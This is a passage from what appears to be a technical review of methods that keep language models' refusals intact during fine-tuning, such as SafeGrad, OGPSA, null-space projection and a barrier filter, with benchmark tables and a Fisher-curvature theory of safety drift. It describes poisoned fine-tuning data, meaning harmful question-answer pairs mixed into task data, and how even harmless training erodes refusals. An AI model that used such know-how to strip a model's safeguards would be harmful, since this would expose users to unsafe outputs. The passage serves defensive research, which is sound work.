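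In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NSPO lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4% on GSM8K and fell from 63.8% to 63.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For comparison, Niu and colleagues trained the same model on safety labels with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. DPO lowered the HarmBench rate to only 5.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 62.6%. NSPO did reduce the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 96.2% to 93.2%.

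Like RLHF, GRPO usually includes a KL divergence penalty to keep the model close to the original. The penalty discourages all change, including the change in refusals that safety training is meant to produce. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability, while adding the penalty preserved that ability but made the safety gains much smaller. NSPO drops the penalty and restricts only changes that affect the recorded tasks. Each NSPO step took 85 seconds for the Llama model, compared with 81 for GRPO without the penalty and 108 with it.

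Some trade-off between safety and general ability remains. Recording 2,000 general examples instead of 500 preserved more ability but left a smaller null space, and the models became less safe. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off had the opposite effect, because it freed more directions for safety training.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead of activations to protect general ability. Its method, OGPSA, computes the gradients of two losses, one on examples of helpful answers and one on examples of truthful answers. It then removes the component of each safety gradient that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients. The result is the direction that lowers the safety loss fastest while leaving the helpfulness and truthfulness losses unchanged to first order. This rule is stricter than the projection described earlier, which acts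 only when two aims conflict, because OGPSA also removes parts of a safety update that would have improved general ability.

They tested it in a standard pipeline that first trains a model to imitate safe responses and then applies DPO. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

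| Test | Before | Standard pipeline | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 64.33% | 51.94% | 63.96% |
| SimpleQA | 3.33% | 0.53% | 3.03% |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55% | 66.92% | 72.35% |
| MMLU | 73.50% | 72.14% | 70.64% |
| StrongReject | 44.83% | 95.53% | 97.14% |
| WildChat | 16.00% | 65.80% | 63.60% |

OGPSA recovered almost all of the lost ability on IFEval and SimpleQA and about half on AdvGLUE, while the safety scores barely changed. The MMLU score fell further than in the standard pipeline. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval rose from 43.3% to 57.7%, still below the original 67.3%, but the WildChat safety score fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

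These experiments suggest that much of the alignment tax is avoidable. The Qwen model learned to refuse almost equally well with and without the projection, so safety did not require most of its loss in following instructions. But some of the tax remains, and Sun and colleagues do not attribute all of it to conflicting gradients. Poor training data and badly calibrated refusals can also make a model less useful, and no projection would correct them.

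Safety training with a small, separate adapter can also reduce general ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes weights in directions almost perpendicular to the main directions the model already uses, with a similarity usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when all the weights are trained. The paper gives this as the reason LoRA can add safety while preserving general ability. But when Sun and colleagues ran their full pipeline on Qwen with LoRA, the model's IFEval score fell to 29.4% and its SimpleQA score fell to zero. Researchers disagree about whether a separate safety subspace exists.

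OGPSA is faster than mixing large amounts of general data into training, but slower than training on safety data alone. In the imitation stage, a run took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 1 hour 49 minutes with safety data alone, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples added. Part of OGPSA's extra time comes from recomputing the two general gradients, which it does every 5 steps during DPO and every 30 during imitation.

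Computing the safety directions only once works less well than refreshing them during training. In a test with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without projection. It was 3.35% when Sun and colleagues refreshed the gradients every 5 steps and 2.91% when they did so every 10. With gradients computed only at the start, it was 1.50%, no better than without projection, although MMLU was slightly higher than in the other runs. A gradient goes out of date as the weights change, like the tangent computed only once in the circle example, whereas recorded layer inputs stay valid as long as every layer satisfies the null-space condition.

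## Fine-tuning experiments with the safety gradient recomputed at every step

Recomputing the safety gradient at every update keeps it from going out of date. Each update then needs an extra pass through the model on a batch of safety examples, but the gradient is always computed at the current weights, as the proofs about projections and barriers require. SafeGrad uses the recomputed gradient in a projection, and Entesari and Fazlyab's fine-tuning filter uses it in a barrier.

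### One step of SafeGrad

At each step, SafeGrad draws one batch from the task data and one from the safety dataset, and computes a gradient on each, g_task and g_safe. If their dot product is negative, the two conflict, and SafeGrad removes the part of g_task that opposes g_safe, using the projection formula derived earlier, to get g′. Otherwise, g′ is g_task. In both cases, SafeGrad then moves the weights against g′ + ρg_safe, where ρ is a constant that is normally 1.

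Suppose g_safe = (1, 1) and g_task = (2, −6). Their dot product is −4 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so g′ = (2, −6) + 2 × (1, 1) = (4, −4). Adding g_safe gives (5, −3), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move by (−0.5, 0.3). The table compares the first-order changes in the losses from this step and three simpler ones.

| Gradient used | Change in weights | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
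| Task only | (−0.2, 0.6) | −4.0 | +0.4 |
| Task plus safety, no projection | (−0.3, 0.5) | −3.6 | +0.2 |
| Projected task gradient | (−0.4, 0.4) | −3.2 | 0 |
| SafeGrad | (−0.5, 0.3) | −2.8 | −0.2 |

The added safety gradient lets SafeGrad reverse earlier drift, as a barrier does when the model exceeds the barrier's limit. But SafeGrad has no such limit, so it pushes the model towards safety at every step and does not guarantee where the safety loss will settle. Yi and colleagues also train with AdamW, which can undo part of the projection.

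Their second change is to the safety loss. The usual loss depends only on the probability of one wanted answer. SafeGrad uses the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's, which takes every possible next token into account. For example, the original model might start its reply with "I" 70% of the time, "Sorry" 25% and "Sure" 5%, and fine-tuning might swap the last two figures. If the wanted answer starts with "I", the usual loss on that token does not change, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.32.

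This loss does not protect the first update of the run. The current model is identical to the original at that point, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The safety gradient becomes nonzero only after the model has begun to drift.

### Harmful scores with SafeGrad

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, on 1,000 examples. Most came from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the rest were harmful questions with harmful answers. Training ran for ten epochs in batches of ten, or 1,000 updates. The safety dataset had 100 examples. The researchers then used Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, to judge the fine-tuned model's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts.

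They compared SafeGrad with several other defences. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the task data. Lisa alternates between training on task data and on safety data, with a penalty that keeps the two phases close together. During fine-tuning, PTST leaves out the safety instructions that normally precede a user's message, then restores them when the model is in use. The table shows harmful scores as percentages.

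| Poison ratio | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's score hardly changed as the share of harmful data grew, and its accuracy on SST-2 averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% without a defence. Results were similar on AG News and GSM8K, and on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

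Yi and colleagues also measured the harmful score throughout the run at a poison ratio of 25%. It stayed low with SafeGrad and rose steadily with SafeInstr and Lisa. These repeated measurements are more relevant to per-step invariance than a final score, although the model could still have changed between tests.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from projection. At a poison ratio of 20%, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 11.7% with the usual safety loss, against 32.7% for SafeInstr, which used the same number of safety examples. But SafeInstr's 100 safety examples were mixed with 1,000 others, while SafeGrad used a full safety batch in every update, so the difference may come as much from the weight on safety as from the projection. Switching SafeGrad to the KL loss lowered its score to 4.4%. The KL loss made the most difference when safety data was scarce. With ten safety examples,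 the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the usual one.

SafeGrad removes only a small part of the task gradient. The cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 on purely harmless data and fell to −0.05, −0.09, −0.13 and −0.16 as the share of harmful examples rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Even at −0.16, the projected gradient keeps 98.7% of its length, which helps explain why SafeGrad reduces accuracy so little. But a small opposing component can still do a lot of damage when it is repeated over 1,000 updates in roughly the same direction.

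### Does harmless data conflict with safety?

Yi and colleagues conclude from the figure of 0.02 that harmless data causes no conflict. This is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which ordinary data weakened refusals. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports the opposite result. It scores each layer by whether the fine-tuning gradient points towards or against safety, using the weights from before training. The scores were negative (against safety) on GSM8K's harmless maths problems as well as on harmful data. They stayed negative with AsFT, and with safety examples mixed into the training data.

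Both measurements could be right, since they use different losses, models and stages of training. The average cosine can also be near zero even when many individual batches conflict. Curvature can make safety worse even without first-order conflict, as in the circle example, where every update was perpendicular to the safety gradient.

When the gradients don't conflict, SafeGrad reduces to task training with a KL penalty, which may be enough to preserve safety. Seth and colleagues tested this kind of defence on harmless data. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3% of harmful prompts before training, 51.9% after ordinary training on legal text, and 93.6% after training with the defence they list as "SafeGrad/Vaccine". On programming data, a smaller Llama model went from 78.1% to 13.6% without the defence and to 89.0% with it. These are single runs, and the combined label makes it unclear how much of the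 improvement came from gradient projection. The defence also raised refusal rates above their original levels, so it did not keep the property fixed.

### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

SafeGrad projects against one direction at a time, the average safety gradient of the current batch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, find that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, so a few directions account for most of them. Task gradients spread over many more directions and often point against the safety gradients. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with this subspace.

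If safety gradients really do lie in a small subspace, they are much easier to estimate. Noise in a small safety batch can point in almost any direction, so a trainer who knows the subspace can discard the noise outside it. SPF's main safety direction can be estimated from a single example. *Safety at One Shot* similarly found that, after harmful fine-tuning, training on one safety example restored alignment within a few epochs, regardless of model size or the number of harmful examples. SafeGrad's good result with ten examples also suggests that a small safety batch can be enough.

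GuardSpace, by contrast, needed about 220 harmful prompts, because activations vary with the topic. A gradient gives the change that makes the model more likely to refuse, and that change may be similar for questions about malware and fraud.

SPF also comes with a proof that training converges on the task while the drift in safety stays bounded. This guarantee is weaker than invariance because it allows safety to get worse within the bound. For example, adding up the earlier bound for a finite step shows that T updates, each of length s and exactly perpendicular to the current safety gradient, can raise the safety loss by at most T × Ls²/2. Since the smoothness constant L is unknown for a large language model, a developer can't use such a bound to predict how far refusals might fall. The practical case for SPF rests on experiments, in which it kept task performance and recovered nearly all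 of the model's original safety, even after long runs and training on harmful data.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

SafeGrad and most related methods work with the average safety loss, which can hide large rises on a few examples. Entesari and Fazlyab calculate what share of examples can fail while the average stays within a limit. Let Δ be the rise in loss on one safety example since before fine-tuning, and count the example as a failure if Δ exceeds a threshold τ. If Δ is slightly above τ on the failures and zero on the rest, the share of failures can be nearly μ/τ while the mean of Δ stays within a limit of μ.

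That calculation assumes no example improves. If some do, their gains offset the losses in the mean. For example, if half the examples got worse by 1 and the other half improved by 1, the mean would not change.

Their filter therefore limits the share of examples for which Δ exceeds τ to at most α, with τ = 0.1 and α = 5% in the main experiments. Like a refusal rate, this share has no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp:

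max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ))

The ramp is at least 1 for every example over the threshold and never below 0 for the others, so its average is at least the share of examples over the threshold. Keeping the average below 5% therefore keeps that share below 5%.

With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp equals 10Δ for any example that has got worse and 0 for any that has not. The constraint therefore limits the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to at most 0.005. This is still a limit on an average, but it is very strict, and improvements can't offset failures.

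The ramp is also much stricter than the 5% rule it replaces. If the loss rises by 0.5 on 4% of the examples, the rule is met, but the ramp gives each of those examples a value of 5, so its average is 0.2, four times the limit. A developer may welcome this, because the ramp limits both the number and size of failures. But every worsened example gets the same weight in the safety gradient, whether its loss has risen by 0.01 or by 2. An exponential curve, which Entesari and Fazlyab also consider, would give the worst examples the most weight.

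The filter sets g to the ramp's average minus α and applies the barrier formula derived earlier. Each step estimates g from only ten safety examples, so one example whose loss has risen by more than 0.05 is enough to break the limit for that batch. Since the loss covers the whole answer, this happens when an answer becomes about 5% less likely, so the filter probably intervenes often. The margin for noise described earlier is meant for the opposite case, when a batch looks safer than the full dataset, but Entesari and Fazlyab list no value for it among their settings.

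The limits mattered little. When the researchers raised α from 1% to 20% in one test, the harmful score stayed between 30% and 32%, and task accuracy changed by one point. They interpret this as a sign of robustness. It also means that a developer who accepted more safety failures in the hope of better task performance would have gained almost nothing.

### The comparison at a poison ratio of 50%

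Entesari and Fazlyab compared their filter with seven other defences on two recent Qwen models from Alibaba and on Llama-3.1-8B. They first aligned each model, which for most of the defences meant training it for three epochs on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs, or 2,000 updates, on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

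Like the filter, SafeGrad, Lisa, AsFT and SaLoRA act during fine-tuning. Vaccine and Booster change the alignment stage so that later fine-tuning should do less damage. SafeLoRA acts only after training, when it projects parts of the LoRA adapter onto a subspace associated with safety. The first table gives average harmful scores in per cent, where "before" means after ordinary alignment but before fine-tuning.

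| Method | Qwen 4B, SST-2 | Qwen 4B, AG News | Qwen 4B, GSM8K | Qwen 9B, SST-2 | Qwen 9B, AG News | Qwen 9B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, SST-2 | Llama 8B, AG News | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| No defence | 54.6 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
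| Booster | 66.5 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Lisa | 48.9 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 84.8 |
| SaLoRA | 54.0 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| AsFT | 37.1 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 52.9 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
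| Filter | 34.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |

The filter, AsFT and SafeLoRA all ended close to the starting level in every column, and the differences between them are mostly within the variation between seeds. On the two classification tasks, the filter came within about five points of the accuracy reached without a defence. But SafeLoRA repairs the model only at the end of the run, so every earlier checkpoint is as unsafe as in ordinary fine-tuning.

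GSM8K separates the methods better, because there is more to learn. This table gives accuracy on it in per cent.

| Method | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| No defence | 63.3 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Vaccine | 37.8 | 22.7 | 14.0 |
| Booster | 42.7 | 59.7 | 34.2 |
| Lisa | 29.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| SaLoRA | 65.5 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| SafeGrad | 54.2 | 31.7 | 35.8 |
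| AsFT | 13.8 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 13.5 | 25.8 | 17.3 |
| Filter | 26.7 | 32.5 | 26.8 |

AsFT and SafeLoRA kept the 4-billion-weight Qwen model safe, but it learned no maths. With the filter, it reached 26.7% accuracy, well short of the 63.3% without a defence. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be compared by how much the model learns while harm stays at its starting level, and by that measure the filter does best on average for all three models. The average is uncertain, though, because its standard deviation on the small Qwen model is 11 points, and in a separate run the filter reached only 14%, below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

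The accuracy figures also call for caution. The small Qwen model scored only 28% before either stage of training, which is very low for a recent model. The test cut off answers after 256 tokens, so part of what the model learned from undefended training may have been to write shorter solutions.

A developer willing to accept slightly more harm for higher accuracy might prefer SafeGrad. On GSM8K with a poison ratio of 5%, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%, while the filter had a harmful score of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%. The filter also did not always keep the harmful score at its starting level. The score was 3.6 points higher at this poison ratio and 5.4 points higher at 25%.

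SaLoRA did no better than no defence. This may be partly because the version in this comparison removes a precomputed direction from the gradient at each step, whereas the original builds the projection into the adapter, where the optimiser can't undo it. The small Qwen model was less safe with Vaccine or Booster than with no defence. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that Vaccine can also backfire on harmless data. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations along the task gradient, which can push them towards harmful behaviour when there are no harmful examples to learn from.

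This comparison reports harmful scores only for the final model, so it can't show whether the filter enforces the limit at every step, which is its main claimed advantage. A version that replaces the barrier with an adaptive penalty, which reacts only after a violation, provides a partial check. Its final harmful score on GSM8K was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the filter in the same test, but on SST-2 the two were about equal. Scores from a series of checkpoints would show whether the barrier also kept the model safer during training.

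### Why SafeGrad looks so much weaker here

SafeGrad's harmful score was about 4% in its own paper and 44.5% or more in this comparison. The higher poison ratio explains little of the gap. Entesari and Fazlyab also tested lower ratios on the small Qwen model with SST-2, and SafeGrad scored 37.7% at 5%, 39.3% at 10% and 41.5% at 25%, which is ten times its score at the 25% ratio in its own paper.

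The judge and the starting model probably matter more. Entesari and Fazlyab used beaver-dam-7b, a moderation model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and counted answers above 0.4 as harmful. After the alignment stage, half of the small Qwen model's answers had probabilities between 0.16 and 0.50, so a slight change in tone can move many answers across the cut-off. By this measure, 35% of the aligned model's answers were already harmful, and SafeGrad's KL loss trains the model to stay close to that aligned model. From that starting point, the harmful share rose by 9.5 points with SafeGrad and 19.6 points without a defence.

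The run was also twice as long and used newer models, and no experiment separates these effects from the rest.

Rankings by other researchers are no more consistent. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tested several defences on three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, scoring them with a moderation classifier from the same source as beaver-dam-7b. SafeGrad's average harmful score was about 2.4 points higher than Lisa's and roughly equal to AsFT's. In SafeGrad's own paper, however, Lisa's average on SST-2 was eight times SafeGrad's. When Seth and colleagues tested on harmless data, AsFT and Lisa barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, although AsFT was among the safest methods in the comparison above. A developer choosing between these methods would need to test them on their own model and data.

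### Preserving a poor starting point

The aligned Llama model gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test prompts before fine-tuning began. The filter is meant only to limit how much worse a model gets, and it did so, keeping that figure between 77.6% and 79.4%. The model was therefore still unsafe by this judge's standard.

The alignment stage had already made Llama and the larger Qwen model more harmful. Llama's harmful score was 55.3% before that stage, and the larger Qwen model's rose from 43.4% to 54.6% during it. Only the small Qwen model became safer. The stage trained the models on answers labelled safe. If many of these were helpful replies instead of refusals, the models may have learned to answer more often.

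The filter preserved safety less well in models that started with lower harmful scores. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the experiment with models aligned by Antibody, a defence with its own alignment stage, which lowered their harmful scores to 20.4% for the small Qwen model, 22.4% for the larger one and 42.6% for Llama. Fine-tuning with the filter then raised the score by 12 to 22 points in all nine combinations of model and task. On the small Qwen model with SST-2, for example, it rose from 20.4% to 37.8%.

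They suggest that the loss on the safety dataset does not fully measure the extra safety that Antibody adds. They had also chosen the filter's limits for the ordinary aligned models, and a safer model may need tighter ones. The filter controls the probabilities of 5,000 particular answers, and those can stay nearly constant while the model becomes more likely to answer other harmful questions.

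## Theory and measurement of how safety drifts through the weights

Ordinary training data can weaken refusals even when its gradients barely oppose the safety gradient, so gradient conflict at the start of a run can't explain all the damage. Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which training starts in a direction that doesn't affect safety and then curves towards one that does.

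### Fisher information as a measure of sensitivity

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. Damage is the drop in this number. They assume that the original model already gives every answer its ideal probability, in which case the damage equals the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the current model's. This divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. The effect of a small change Δθ in the weights therefore depends on curvature:

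damage ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, a researcher computes the gradient of an answer's log-probability, multiplies the gradient by its own transpose, and averages the result over many answers. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step changes the answers most. A step of 0.1 does damage of 0.5 along a direction with eigenvalue 100, but only 0.00005 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

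If only a few directions are sensitive, random updates should be almost harmless. On average, a fraction d/n of a random direction's squared length lies in a given d-dimensional subspace, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that fraction is one in 7 million. Fine-tuning updates, however, are far from random because they follow the gradient of a task.

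### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues' main result applies when a model and a task together meet three requirements, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F has d large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
- **Initial orthogonality:** at the start, the task gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
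- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at a rate of at least γ.

The proof treats training as continuous motion, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The weights move with velocity −g. Their acceleration is the rate at which −g changes along the path, which the chain rule gives as ∇g·g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The position after a short time is therefore

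θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² ∇g·g + …

Initial orthogonality means that the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive subspace. Curvature coupling means that the second term does contribute, so the drift into the subspace, weighted by sensitivity, is about ½γt² or more. Damage is half the square of this drift:

damage ≳ γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time t multiplies early damage by 16. But if the task gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling t only quadruples the damage. This damage starts sooner, but checking the first gradient would reveal the risk.

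The fourth-power law could explain why a model seems safe for a while and then fails suddenly. The law holds only up to some time t₀, and the proof doesn't establish how many updates that is. The proof also leaves out momentum, noisy batches and the optimiser's rescaling.

### A path can curve without leaving the safe region

The three requirements don't quite guarantee the fourth-power law. For example, an invented model with two weights, x and y, starts at (0, 0) and trains on the task loss −x − xy. The weights first move along x. As x grows, training also increases y, which is soon about t²/2.

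If the safety loss is y²/2, only y is sensitive, and the damage is about t⁴/8, which matches the law. If the safety loss is instead (y − x²/2)²/2, the Fisher matrix at the start is the same, and all three requirements still hold with γ = 1. But the safe weights now lie along the curve y = x²/2, and training nearly follows that curve, so the damage grows only with the eighth power of time.

| Time | Damage with safety loss y²/2 | Damage with safety loss (y − x²/2)²/2 |
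|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The proof allows this outcome. Its lower bound on damage is the fourth-power term minus an error that can grow with t³, and for small t, t³ is larger than t⁴. In another appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive subspace rotate, and the law then holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation. Damage is therefore likely, but not inevitable, when the path bends and the safe region does not bend with it.

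### Directions fixed at the start and directions recomputed

The theorem covers ordinary fine-tuning that only starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, not methods that project every update. The paper's abstract is broader, describing the curvature effect as invisible to all existing defences. If a trainer computes the sensitive subspace once and removes the part of every update that lies in it, the total movement stays perpendicular to the original subspace for the whole run.

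Such a method can still fail if the sensitive subspace rotates. A direction that was harmless at the start may become harmful, like the tangent computed once in the circle example. The risk applies to gradients or Fisher directions that a trainer never refreshes. It is smaller for null-space methods such as GuardSpace, by Zhang and colleagues, than for the method of Peng and colleagues, which leaves many matrices unconstrained.

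The theory is much less discouraging for directions that are recomputed at every step. Springer and colleagues themselves say that drift follows "unless projections are continuously updated to track the evolving sensitive subspace".

Entesari and Fazlyab's filter and SafeGrad both come close to this. Under the assumptions above, the safety gradient starts at zero, as with SafeGrad's KL loss. After a small movement Δθ it is about FΔθ, which is largest when the weights have moved in a sensitive direction. With exact gradients and continuous motion, projection would stop the safety loss from rising. The remaining errors come from finite steps, noisy batches and the optimiser, as described earlier.

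### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and used them to estimate F separately for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. Part of the fall is due to the method, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the steep fall among the largest ones is still evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

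Next, they fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from each weight change ΔW. A judge model rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how harmful the answers to 520 requests were. When they trained all the weights, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that raised harmfulness more. On Llama, for example, training on bad medical advice raised harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.65, while training on summarising conversations raised it to 1.77.

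One exception was a dataset of 100 Alpaca examples, selected in earlier work because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but its overlap score was not clearly different from those of the benign datasets. The researchers suggest that noise from compressing the gradients, or the variety of the Alpaca data, may be responsible.

With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest either that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that curvature matters more when updates are restricted. This is a serious gap, because most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier used LoRA. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with LoRA, Llama's score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, whether it was trained on summaries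 or maths problems.

The overlap score uses the weights after training, so it can flag a finished model before anyone runs a safety test, but it can't predict damage before training. It also measures the weights' final position, whereas the theory's central claim is about their path during training. The experiments did not measure the coupling γ or test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

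Calculating γ requires only the product ∇g·g, not the full matrix of second derivatives, which would take too much computation. A researcher can approximate this product by computing the task gradient at two nearby points along the gradient's own direction. A direct test on a small model therefore looks feasible, although Springer and colleagues consider the required second derivatives too demanding to compute.

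*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) measured drift more directly. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public dataset, and compared the total weight change at each step with several fixed directions. Movement along two "danger" directions rose steadily throughout, while movement along a safety direction stayed near zero, so a developer who monitored only the safety direction would have seen almost no change. The steady rise looks more like drift from an initial overlap than drift that starts slowly and accelerates, although one plotted run isn't enough to determine the exact power.

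### Harmless data without conflicting outliers

If a few unusual examples caused most of the damage, a developer could filter them out. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions with additional safety training. They used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by how strongly they should conflict with safety, then fine-tuned each model on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

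| Model | Before | 100 random examples | Lowest conflict, first ranking | Lowest conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict data reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but every model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it. They ranked the data before training, so conflict could develop during the run, as curvature coupling would predict.

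Wang and colleagues add that the damage depends on the change in behaviour that training requires, as well as on the content of the data.

### The routing account of lost refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a model can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning breaks the routing from recognition to refusal. They locate the break in the last layers.

Their first evidence is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F, which they measured for each weight matrix. Safety training had lowered the sharpness of refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection. In a comparison using science questions, it rose only about 1.2-fold there.

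Part of this rise may have occurred only because refusals had become less likely. Guo and colleagues compute F on fixed refusal answers, and the gradient for an answer shrinks as the model gives it a higher probability. If the probability of a word falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the word's own score grows from 0.01 to 0.1, and its square grows 100-fold. This could explain a general rise in sharpness, but not why sharpness rose in the last layers and not the middle ones.

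The researchers also used the logit lens to examine what each layer contributes to the first word of a reply. This technique applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would favour if it stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher, so the model began its reply with one of those.

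In a further test, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. Only the output step comes after the final layer, so copying that activation transfers nearly everything that determines the first word, wherever the damage began. Copying earlier layers' activations restored less. This result is more informative about where the damage lies, because it means the fine-tuned model's later layers were still turning the safe model's activations into compliance.

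The ease of repair also supports the routing account. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of unsafe answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, it took 50. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, lowered the share from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 extra safety examples. The apology makes refusal the natural continuation for any request, but it contains no information about which requests are harmful.

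Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* by studying the shape of the loss on harmful content. They find that fine-tuning preserves this shape whichever method a developer uses, and infer that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

Training damaged refusal more than general ability, but the standard Llama model's MMLU score still fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. These runs were harsh, and a gentler one might do less damage or damage other parts of the network.

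LoRA's protection weakened with more data in the Llama version with the most safety training, as it had in the standard model. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.0% after 100 examples to 31.2% after 5,000. With an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes matter less, the share rose from 42.1% to 49.4%. Guo and colleagues conclude that limiting sharpness keeps the model refusing for longer but can't prevent drift from accumulating.

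### Distance moved is a poor guide to damage

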